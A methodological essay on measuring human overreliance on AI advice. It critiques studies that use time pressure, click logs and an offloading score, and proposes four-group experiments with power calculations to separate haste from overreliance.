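| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | Switched pages 3–4 times in ten seconds, with one click per visit | Looked at the chatbot's answer, then ranked many items in a row |
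| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly, then pasted a long passage | Clicked on precise spots, typed and deleted |
| Hesitating before a question | Quiz | Paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chatbot | Pattern absent |

Only seven people showed the rapid switching pattern, and only nine showed the hesitation pattern. Each window also starts one second after the previous one, so a minute of one person's work appears in dozens of nearly identical windows. If the significance tests treated each window as an independent observation, the differences are less certain than the tests suggest.

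### Which patterns haste could produce

Liu and colleagues concede that quick acceptance in these tasks could be time management, and their design made this likely. They chose the time limit so that people could finish the quiz with the chatbot's help, then adjusted the other two tasks so that people would need the chatbot to finish in time. They also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that those who didn't take the experiment seriously might be paid less.

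All participants had fifteen minutes, so the limit alone can't explain why they differed. But it puts more pressure on slow readers, who have more reason to paste whole paragraphs and less time to find errors in them. Frequent pasting and errors left in the text would then be correlated even if everyone had the same opinion of the chatbot.

Pasting also raises the score directly, because the score is a share of all the planted errors, including those the person never saw. Someone who pastes six paragraphs of a flawed itinerary will usually import more errors than someone who pastes one, even if neither checks anything. Someone who runs out of time with half an itinerary gets a lower overreliance score because they wrote less.

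Haste could therefore produce the frequent pasting and quick scrolling. It could also explain why some people skipped the initial reading, since someone who expects to run out of time may start prompting at once.

The quiz offers better evidence because people also did it without the chatbot under the same time limit, so mistakes due to haste should appear in both rankings. People ranked the items significantly worse with the chatbot, so its false ranking influenced them. But the rapid switching between pages doesn't show why they followed it. Anyone copying a list of fifteen items will keep looking back at it, because few people can remember the whole list.

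Hesitation is the hardest pattern to explain by haste, because someone who only wanted to save time would have copied the chatbot's ranking at the start. The people who hesitated asked the chatbot questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" before they adopted its answer. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me".

Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. That seems unfair, because the quiz didn't allow outside information. Participants could only think it through themselves or question a chatbot instructed to defend its errors. They did check, but questioning the chatbot was a poor way to do it. Time pressure may still have contributed by cutting the argument short.

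The written accounts people gave after each task don't establish their motives either. One person with high overreliance reported that "after a rough review" the summary seemed consistent with the article. This could describe overconfidence or a deliberate decision to stop checking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what people were thinking. In pilot tests they asked people to think aloud, but unsupervised participants stopped talking, and supervised ones found that it added to their mental load.

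The uncertainty matters because Liu and colleagues propose that software detect these patterns and intervene. For example, it could limit how fast people scroll when they seem to be skimming, but that would slow down someone who was skimming because they were short of time. Liu and colleagues do caution that the same behaviour can carry different risks for different users.

### Counting the steps that AI saves

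Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much work people hand over to an AI, whether or not its output is correct. They record keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and use a language model to turn the recording into a list of steps, such as editing a page's layout. For each step that involved AI, a model then estimates the steps that an average person would have needed to get the same result alone. If *n* is the number of steps observed and *m* the estimated number without AI, then

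$$\text{offloading score} = \frac{m-n}{m}.$$

Suppose a developer builds a web page in ten steps, seven by hand and three with AI. The model estimates that the three AI steps would have taken four, three and two steps by hand. Without AI, the job would have taken 7 + 9 = 16 steps, so the score is (16 − 10)/16 = 0.375. A second developer uses AI in the same way but has time for ten more steps of testing and polishing by hand. The second developer's score is (26 − 20)/26 = 0.23, although the AI did the same work for both.

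Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications, such as a timer that reminds people to take breaks. Twenty had one hour and twenty had four, and all could use whatever AI tools they liked.

| | 1 hour | 4 hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of the code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand (1–7) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
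| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Number of steps with AI | 17 | 18 | |
| Number of steps without AI | 132 | 157 | |

The comparison does not firmly support Padmakumar and colleagues' conclusion that their score detects a rise in reliance that other measures miss. The share of code attributed to AI was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, and with only 40 people, p-values of 0.018 and 0.072 give little reason to prefer one measure to the other.

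A simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI, also works nearly as well. It differed significantly between the groups, and calculating it requires no estimate of what people would have done without AI. If every AI step had replaced six human steps in both groups, the average shares alone would give scores of about 0.45 and 0.33, close to the published ones.

Developers with four hours used AI in about as many steps as those with one hour, but they tended to do more by hand. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from this extra manual work, as in the example of the second developer. But the deadline also seems to have changed how people used the AI's output. Developers with one hour reused it directly in 25.6% of the classified interactions and left it unused in 15.6%, compared with 11.9% and 22.8% for those with four hours.

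### Estimating what people would have done alone

The score depends on *m*, which nobody observed. Padmakumar and colleagues instruct the model to describe realistic human steps that would produce the same code changes, but don't tell it how much time the person had. In one case, a developer accepted a batch of AI changes that adapted a page to phone screens. The model replaced this one step with nine, including running tests and writing a description of the changes.

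A developer with an hour and no AI might have done only three of those nine steps and accepted a cruder layout. The estimated saving on this part of the job would then be two thirds instead of eight ninths. The method probably exaggerates the saving more for the one-hour group, because people with four hours had more time to do all nine steps. Accounting for the deadline could reduce the gap between the groups.

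The estimate can also include work that nobody would have done. Some developers told the interviewers that they hadn't known certain features were in their code. They probably wouldn't have built those features by hand, but the model still counts the steps needed to build them.

Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of the developers to rate simulated steps based on their own recordings. In more than 60% of the ratings, the developers agreed that the steps were a reasonable way to reach the same goal, and in about 15% they disagreed. But a reasonable step can still take longer than the person had. In another test, simulated workflows were more similar to human workflows for the same task than to those for other tasks, which shows little more than that the simulated steps were relevant to the task.

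The researchers also excluded and replaced four people for finishing too quickly, taking too long or not using AI. Someone who doesn't use AI has an offloading score of zero, so leaving these people out would distort the comparison if the deadline affected who chose to work without AI.

A high offloading score isn't meant to show overreliance by itself, so Padmakumar and colleagues also asked each developer ten questions about how their own code worked. The correlation between offloading and recall was −0.145, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group of 40. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out the 30% of developers who combined moderate or high offloading with good recall, but leaving out the people who contradict a trend will strengthen almost any trend.

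Several of the developers who were left out had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. Four of the seven developers with high offloading and poor recall said they could have done the task alone but used AI out of habit or to finish faster. Whether they relied on it too much depends on whether they would ever need to understand the code again. A developer who will never maintain a break timer, for example, has little reason to remember how it stores its history.

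### A confound and a yardstick

Liu and colleagues treat time pressure as a confound that could explain the behaviour they observed. Padmakumar and colleagues instead use time pressure to validate their reliance score. They argue that people are known to rely more on AI under time pressure, so a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group.

They overstate how consistently the experiments they cite support this claim. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people with less viewing time changed more answers, mostly because they disagreed with the system more often. Under Haduong and Smith's time limit, people who saw explanations took less of the AI's good advice. The AI-before group in Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzle experiment fits the claim best.

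Developers with one hour might type faster and test their work less than those with more time. A score that tracked either habit could distinguish the two groups without measuring reliance on AI. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they validated their score only against time pressure.

Both teams can still be right about deadlines, because one measures reliance and the other measures overreliance. Suppose a developer would write a page's layout by hand if she had four hours, but with only one hour she asks an AI for it, looks it over and finds that it works. The deadline has increased her reliance, so the offloading score should rise. But she hasn't overrelied on the AI, because she accepted nothing wrong and used her time well.

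The opposite can happen in the summarising task. A person might paste the same chatbot summary with or without a deadline but overlook the word "cells" only when in a hurry. Overreliance as Liu and colleagues score it would then be higher under the deadline, although the person gave the chatbot the same amount of work.

A deadline can therefore be a reasonable way to test a measure of how much work people delegate, provided that they do delegate more under time pressure. It would be a poor way to test a measure of overreliance, because a deadline can also make it sensible to delegate more.

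### Why a fast acceptance is ambiguous

Outcome-based scores record the final answer but not whether anyone checked it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) points out that nearly every study includes some measure of reliance, while scepticism and verification often go unmeasured. Response time is an obvious substitute, since someone who accepts a long answer in two seconds can't have checked it thoroughly, but a quick decision can have other causes.

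People choose quickly whenever they strongly prefer one option, so a fast choice is not necessarily an intuitive one. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) asked 25 people to choose repeatedly between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the amounts on offer more often made the selfish option the attractive one. The difference in speed disappeared once the researchers accounted for the strength of each preference. Similarly, someone who already knows the capital of Kiribati can accept an AI's correct answer at once without being careless.

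People may also check a suggestion after accepting it, which a log that stopped at the moment of acceptance would miss. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers using Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, and asked them to label what they had been doing at each moment. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before evaluating it, for example because they wanted to see the finished function first. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting.

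Users of coding agents can postpone their checks even further. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. They may be supervising the agent differently rather than less.

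### Slow decisions, long looks and opened sources

A long response time doesn't prove careful checking. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy among 391 people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test without AI. With AI advice, some of the extra time may be the time it takes to change an answer. For this reason, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), in which people used a slider to revise an estimate after seeing an AI's recommendation, warns against interpreting response times causally. Comparing only people who took equally long would therefore be misleading too.

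Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented disease from images of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. He told some of them that the disease was deadly and offered them a larger bonus. These people took longer over their decisions with the AI but accepted more of its errors.

When the stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice. At high stakes, extra time apparently no longer helped, but it did no detectable harm. The odds ratio for extra time is 3.09 at low stakes, and the adjustment for high stakes multiplies it by 0.32, which gives almost exactly 1. Johnson reports that people deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer at high stakes, but his estimates don't quite support this.

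Eye tracking is more informative than time alone because it shows where people look. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate reliance in a monitoring task where people had to balance deciding quickly against verifying the AI's messages. But people can look at an AI's suggestion without checking it. *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making* (Cao and Huang, 2022) found that people who spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestion agreed with it more. Time spent looking at the evidence would be a better sign of checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence scored lower on a questionnaire about trusting the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations scored higher.

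Opening a source is more direct evidence that someone tried to check. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking it, because people who rely heavily on a chatbot and seldom verify anything may be overrelying even when the usual scores look fine. Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked it in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers included links to sources, most of them accurate.

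When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Most of those who opened one still gave the AI's wrong answer, perhaps because they read the wrong passage or found nothing that settled the question. The comparison doesn't show how much the sources helped, because people chose whether to open them.

How often people check sources can depend on whether someone is watching. Participants who thought aloud as they worked in an earlier study by the same team opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment, where 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who did open a source spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. Because participants received a fixed payment, every extra minute lowered their hourly pay, which may have led some to leave the sources unopened even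 without a deadline.

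## Experiments that separate haste from overreliance

A log of clicks doesn't show what someone would have done with more time or without the AI. An experiment can show this for groups of people by varying the time limit and access to the AI independently. Liu and colleagues, who gave everyone the same fifteen minutes, argue that scores based on final answers cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". That is true of a single score, but researchers can learn more by comparing scores across conditions.

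### Choosing the questions

For each question, the researcher chooses in advance one wrong answer for the AI to recommend. The researcher can then count how often people without AI give the same answer.

A pilot group then answers the questions alone, which measures how hard they are to solve. Jones and colleagues did this with 90 students before their chatbot experiments. On average, 47% of the students answered each of the 30 two-option questions correctly, but the share ranged from 19% to 88% across questions.

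The researcher uses another pilot group to measure how hard the answers are to check. These people see each question with a proposed answer, which is right half the time, and say whether it is right. The researcher records how long they take, how many wrong answers they catch and how many right ones they reject.

Researchers who know how long each question takes to check can test more precisely whether a deadline raises overreliance by cutting checks short. Suppose the time limits are twenty seconds and two minutes. If cutting checks short is the cause, overreliance should rise under the shorter limit mainly on questions that take about forty seconds to check, because a five-second check fits within both limits and a five-minute check fits within neither. A researcher who finds the same rise on all these questions should look for another explanation.

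### Four groups

The main experiment randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, and with a short or long time limit. All four groups answer the same questions. For people with AI, a random draw for each question determines whether the AI gives the right answer or a wrong one chosen in advance.

The random draw matters because the questions a real AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people checking facts without the AI assistant were right on 71.3% of the examples the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. A researcher who compared people's accuracy on right and wrong advice would therefore find a gap of about ten points even if everyone ignored the AI. Showing every question with right advice to some people and wrong advice to others removes this gap.

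*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers need a baseline to separate reliance from what would have happened anyway, and the groups without AI provide it. Researchers who have this baseline don't always use it fully. In an experiment from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two best candidate answers. Their accuracy was 17.4 points above the no-AI baseline on items the AI got right. On items the AI got wrong, it was 5.3 points above the baseline, which was not a significant gain.

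The paper interprets this asymmetry as overreliance. But people did at least as well with the AI as without it, even when its preferred answer was wrong, so the comparison provides no evidence that the AI hurt their performance overall. It may have misled some people and helped others, since the second candidate could be right when the first was wrong.

With all four groups, the researcher can make these comparisons:

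| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Chosen wrong answer, short limit minus long limit, without AI | The effect of haste alone |
| Chosen wrong answer, wrong advice minus no AI, long limit | Excess adoption when people have time |
| Chosen wrong answer, wrong advice minus no AI, short limit | Excess adoption when people are in a hurry |
| Excess adoption, short limit minus long limit | Whether the deadline makes people more dependent on the AI |
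| Right answer, right advice minus no AI, at each limit | How much the AI helps |

Counting the specific wrong answer matters because a deadline can increase some mistakes more than others. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the shorter limit lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on bags without one. Hurried people would therefore agree by accident more often with an AI that overlooks weapons than with one that raises false alarms.

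The researcher also has to decide whether the AI's answer appears automatically or only on request. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Steven Shaw recommends letting people choose whether and how to consult a real assistant, while controlling its accuracy only on the question under study. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the groups stay comparable only if the researcher includes everyone who had access in the analysis, even those who never asked. If few people ask, the average effect will be small even if the advice strongly affects those who do.

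### A worked example

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people give the chosen wrong answer at these rates:

| | Long limit | Short limit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| With wrong advice | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Excess adoption | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The deadline raises acceptance of wrong advice from 30% to 50%, but 15 of those 20 points also appear among people who had no AI, so they can be explained without AI. Excess adoption therefore rises by only five points. A study without the no-AI groups would report only the 20-point rise.

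### How the choice of scale changes the result

Many researchers analyse right and wrong answers with logistic regression, which works in log-odds. The log-odds of an error rate *p* are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the example, the deadline raises the log-odds of the wrong answer by 1.10 without AI (from −2.20 to −1.10) and by 0.85 with wrong AI advice (from −0.85 to 0). The deadline therefore has a smaller effect on people with AI when measured in log-odds, but a larger one when measured in percentage points. A researcher using percentage points could conclude that deadlines make people more dependent on AI, while one using log-odds could conclude that AI softens the effect of deadlines.

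Two factors interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and the interaction is called removable if it disappears when the outcome is expressed on another scale. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated data, in which an interaction is statistically significant until the analyst takes the logarithm of the outcome.

*Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives a medical example. Compared with people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, people who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk of lung cancer, people who only worked with asbestos had 10.2 times, and people who did both had 43.1 times. The last figure would be 30.9 if the extra risks added up and 221 if the relative risks multiplied. The observed risk is somewhat higher than the additive figure, though not significantly so, and much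 lower than the multiplicative one.

The time-limit experiment by Shaw and Nave has the same ambiguity, because the harm from wrong advice shrank, stayed about the same or grew under the deadline, depending on the scale. Among frequent users of the assistant, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points without the limit and 20 with it, compared with puzzles they solved alone. The odds of a right answer fell to 0.25 times the unaided odds without the limit and 0.28 times with it. As a share of the right answers people gave alone, the loss grew from 57% without the limit to 63% with it.

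The purpose of the study should determine the choice of scale. Berrington de González and Cox note that differences in probability correspond to numbers of people, which is what matters for public health. For the same reason, a hospital that wants to know how many more errors a deadline will cause should use percentage points.

Dividing excess adoption by its ceiling estimates the share of people who copy the AI, which is 22% (0.20/0.90) with the long time limit and 33% (0.25/0.75) with the short one. This assumes that people who would have erred without the AI are as likely to copy it as everyone else. If they copy more, perhaps because they find the question hard, the true shares are higher.

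Log-odds are convenient for fitting models, but few people have a practical reason to care about them. Researchers who use logistic regression can still answer the question in probabilities. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Richardson et al., 2023) explains that a logistic model tests whether effects multiply, but that analysts can recombine its estimates to test whether they add. The safest course is to choose the scale before collecting data and publish the four rates, so that readers can work out the results on other scales.

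If an AI helps people under one time limit and harms them under another, rescaling the scores cannot remove the interaction between AI access and time limit. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, early access to a chatbot raised scores when people had ten minutes and lowered them when they had thirty. The uncertainty in that result comes from the sample size, not the scale.

### How many answers the comparison needs

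Comparing excess adoption across time limits takes far more data than comparing raw acceptance rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each group is roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\sum p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where the sum runs over the error rates in the comparison. For the raw rise from 0.30 to 0.50, the sum is 0.46 and *n* is about 90. For the change in excess adoption, the sum over all four groups is 0.74, *δ* is only 0.05, and *n* is about 2,300.

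Most of this 26-fold increase comes from the smaller difference, because detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as many answers. The rest comes from using four uncertain rates instead of two. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because detecting the interaction of −0.25 on that scale would take about 3,100 answers per group.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers from the same person are usually correlated. If each person sees ten wrong recommendations and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the researcher needs 1.9 times as many answers, or about 440 people in each of the four groups. Zhi and colleagues had about 50 people in each of their eight groups, a size they chose to detect medium-sized effects.

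A null result from a smaller experiment is therefore weak evidence against modest changes in dependence. A significant rise in raw acceptance is fairly easy to get, but it may be due entirely to haste. Published studies could easily report many such rises while the comparison needed to explain them remains too expensive to run.

### Separating efficient acceptance from misplaced confidence

Even when a rise in excess adoption is measured precisely, people may have stopped checking because their time had become more valuable, not because they misjudged the AI. Researchers can test this by varying the rewards, the effort of checking, what people know about the AI's accuracy, or how much time they can choose to spend.

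Charging for extra time lets a researcher calculate when people should check the AI's answers. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check takes one minute and catches half of the errors, and each right answer earns 50 cents. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 cents. The researcher lets people buy extra minutes, at 2 cents each for some and 10 cents for others. Someone who knows the error rate should check at the lower price and skip it at the higher one. Someone who thinks the AI is wrong only 2% of the time values the check at half a cent and skips it at both prices. Telling this person the true error rate should make them start checking at 2 cents, but not at 10.

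The table sets out what each explanation predicts for excess adoption, unless it says otherwise.

| Change | Haste | Efficient acceptance | Misplaced confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time limit | Little change, but the same wrong answer becomes more common without AI too | Rises | High at both limits |
| Larger reward for right answers | Little change while time is short | Falls | Little change, because people see nothing to check |
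| Quicker way to check | Little change unless the check now fits into the time | Falls | Little change |
| True error rate stated | Little change | Little change if people already knew it | Falls |
| Extra time for sale | People buy time, and errors fall with and without AI | People buy time only when a check is worth the price | People don't buy time even when a check is worth more than it costs |

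These predictions assume that each person has a single motive. Most groups will be mixed, and most people probably are too, so an experiment can only estimate how much each motive contributes. A large enough reward may also make an overconfident person check the AI's answer. Because each prediction concerns a change in excess adoption, testing it requires samples as large as those needed to measure the effect of a deadline. Strong manipulations greatly reduce the sample needed. With error rates like those in the example, detecting a change of 15 points takes about 260 answers per group instead of 2,300.

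Marcoccia and colleagues come closest to a proper test of rewards because they varied rewards both with and without AI. In their fourth experiment, with 843 people, those who played for money saw a reminder of the ten-cent stakes before every question. Without AI, money made no difference to the share of correct answers (28% for unpaid people and 27% for paid people). With AI, money raised that share from 11% to 16% and reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Their fifth experiment displayed the advice automatically, and money again raised the share of correct answers only when people had AI (from 7% to 14%).

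Since the money did not help people who worked alone, it must have changed how people with the AI used it. Some of their reliance was therefore a choice they would reconsider for ten cents. But even with the money, they did much worse than people without AI, as the misplaced-confidence explanation predicts. They had no film to consult, so their only alternatives to relying on the AI were to trust their own memory or decline to answer. The money might have had a larger effect if they could have checked the AI's answers.

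*Human-AI Complementarity* offers evidence on what happens when checking is easy. Showing people the evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgement was right. When the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without the assistant, so seeing the evidence did no detectable harm. However, hiding the verdict also removes the answer people might have copied. To isolate the effect of checking effort, a researcher would have to keep the verdict on the screen and vary only how long it takes to verify, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with mazes.

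Stating the AI's accuracy seems the simplest of these changes, but the results of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* suggest that people may not believe the figure or know how to use it. A researcher should therefore also ask people how often they think the AI is wrong. If stating the figure doesn't change their estimates, unchanged behaviour is not evidence for or against misplaced confidence.

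### Equal minutes and unequal pressure

Groups given the same time limit face different time pressure, because people with AI have to read its output, and chatbot users must also type a question and wait. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 240 people to chatbot delays of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. If a task had a 30-second limit, a 20-second delay would leave 10 seconds for everything else.

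The same time limit can also be less strict for people with AI, because the AI saves them work. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, sixty seconds was 70% of the usual time for people working alone and 79% for people who saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle. The tighter limit probably caused some extra errors in the group without AI, which would make the AI's influence under the timer look smaller than it was.

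A researcher could instead give each group the same fraction of the time it takes when unhurried. That would equalise the pressure better but give the groups different numbers of minutes. Equal minutes are more useful to an employer who will set the same deadline whether or not staff use AI. A psychologist studying whether pressure changes people's use of advice has more reason to equalise the pressure. An untimed pilot, run with and without the AI, shows how much the time limits would differ between the two designs. Zhi and colleagues ran such a pilot with 60 people before choosing their limits.

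### Carry-over between conditions

Testing the same people under several conditions requires fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. Rosbach and colleagues chose this approach because pathologists are hard to recruit. But Swaroop and colleagues found that people who have worked under a timer may keep hurrying after it is removed.

Rosbach and colleagues randomised whether people started with or without the countdown, which balances order effects on average without removing them. This did not balance the comparison between working alone and working with the AI, because everyone worked alone first and with the AI two weeks later. Any improvement from practice would therefore look like a benefit of the AI, and remembering the images would make people's second estimates resemble their first.

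Mixing conditions from one question to the next can make an aid's benefit harder to see. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments in which people categorised shapes with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or none. The aid made people more efficient on difficult tasks when they worked with one kind at a time. This gain was less apparent when all the conditions came in random order, perhaps because people could not adjust to an aid whose reliability kept changing.

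The cleanest solution is to give each person one time limit and either AI or no AI throughout. A researcher who cannot do this can randomise the order of the conditions and check whether the first block alone gives the same result.

### Controlling for response time

Comparing reliance on AI only among people who took equally long undoes the random assignment of deadlines, because the deadline itself changes how long people take. Someone who spends twenty seconds on a question may be among the slowest and most careful people in the short-limit group but among the quickest in the long-limit group. Matching people on time therefore mixes the effect of the deadline with differences in character and skill. It also removes much of the effect under study, since a deadline works largely by making people spend less time.

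Johnson faced this problem when he modelled reliance as a function of both the stakes and the decision time, because higher stakes had made people take longer. Dividing people into frequent and infrequent users of the assistant, as Shaw and Nave did, has a similar weakness, because a deadline can change who becomes a frequent user. Researchers can report response time and AI use as outcomes, but the main comparison should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group.

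### Inattentive participants

Online participants who want to finish quickly can look exactly like people who overrely on AI. Suppose one in ten participants clicks whatever the AI recommends, but would click one of five options at random without it. When the advice is wrong, these participants alone add eight points to excess adoption, more than the five-point change in the example. Comparing the time limits removes their effect only if both groups contain the same share of them.

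Researchers usually try to remove such people. Jones and colleagues hid three very easy questions among the real ones, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". In their first experiment they excluded 17 of 140 students, most of them for failing one of these checks and two for averaging less than five seconds per answer. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who spent less than three seconds on at least three puzzles.

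Excluding fast answers is risky in a study of deadlines, because a fixed cut-off removes more people from the hurried group and leaves those the deadline affected least. It is safer to test attention before the time limit starts and apply the same rule to everyone. Jones and colleagues could do this because their participants answered all the questions alone before using the chatbot.

Researchers also need to treat unanswered questions the same way in every group. In the fourth experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with neither AI nor money at stake chose "I don't know" on 32% of the questions, compared with 2% for people with AI. If they had been forced to guess, some would have given the AI's wrong answer, and excess adoption would have been lower. Missed deadlines raise the same issue. Researchers should report how often each group left a question unanswered, and shouldn't count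 a blank as rejecting the AI's advice.

### Too few AI errors, or too many

People can accept wrong advice only on questions where the AI errs, so an accurate AI yields little data on overreliance. The face-matching experiment gave each person two wrong verdicts at each viewing time and collected only 258 answers to wrong advice per viewing time. At two per person, the design in the example would need nearly 1,200 people in each AI group to collect 2,300 such answers, even if every answer were independent.

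Making the AI wrong on half of the questions would cut this to fewer than 180 people answering 26 questions each. But people may notice that the AI is often wrong and stop trusting it, and the experiment would then measure how they treat a bad AI. Feedback makes this loss of trust much more likely, as Jones and colleagues showed with their consistently wrong chatbot. They also cite studies in which people adapted to the quality of a human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were.

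The time limit can also affect how much people learn about the AI. People with more time check more answers, find more errors and so may lower their opinion of the AI sooner. By the end of the session, they may rely on it less partly because they know more about it. The deadline would then have changed people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and a researcher couldn't tell from the session average alone how much each contributed.

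One remedy is to tell everyone the AI's true error rate at the start. Another is to place the errors at random and compare how people respond to the first one, before they have learned from any. Swaroop and colleagues made the AI's first two recommendations correct because early errors can make people distrust it. This keeps early trust similar across people, but it may also make the AI seem better than it is.

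### The closest experiments so far

Several published experiments use most of this design, but none uses all of it and also measures how long the answers take to check.

| Experiment | People without AI at both limits | AI's correctness randomised | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Yes | Yes | Doesn't report how often people without AI gave the AI's bad answers |
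| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | One puzzle per person | Yes | Fewer than 260 unaided answers at each limit |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes, the same people two weeks earlier | No, the AI was real | Few cases in which wrong advice overturned a right judgement |
| Zhi and colleagues | Yes | No planted errors | Measures the quality of essays, not acceptance of errors |

The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues comes closest to separating haste from overreliance, but it doesn't report how often people without AI would choose the same bad medicine the AI recommended. A reanalysis could partly fill this gap. Half of the AI's bad recommendations were for the second-best medicine, and half were for one of three wrong ones. If the AI chose among the wrong ones at random, the missing rate is half the share of people who chose the second-best medicine without AI, plus a sixth of the share who chose a wrong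 one. The published averages don't include these shares, but they could be calculated from the participants' answers.

The result would still be imprecise because few participants worked without AI. Swaroop and colleagues deliberately made the no-AI groups smaller, and their test statistics imply that these groups included only about 40 of the 316 participants. At the reported speeds, they would have given roughly 300 answers without the timer and 550 with it. That might be enough to show whether accidental matches account for most of the 18-point rise in overreliance, but not to detect a five-point change in excess adoption.
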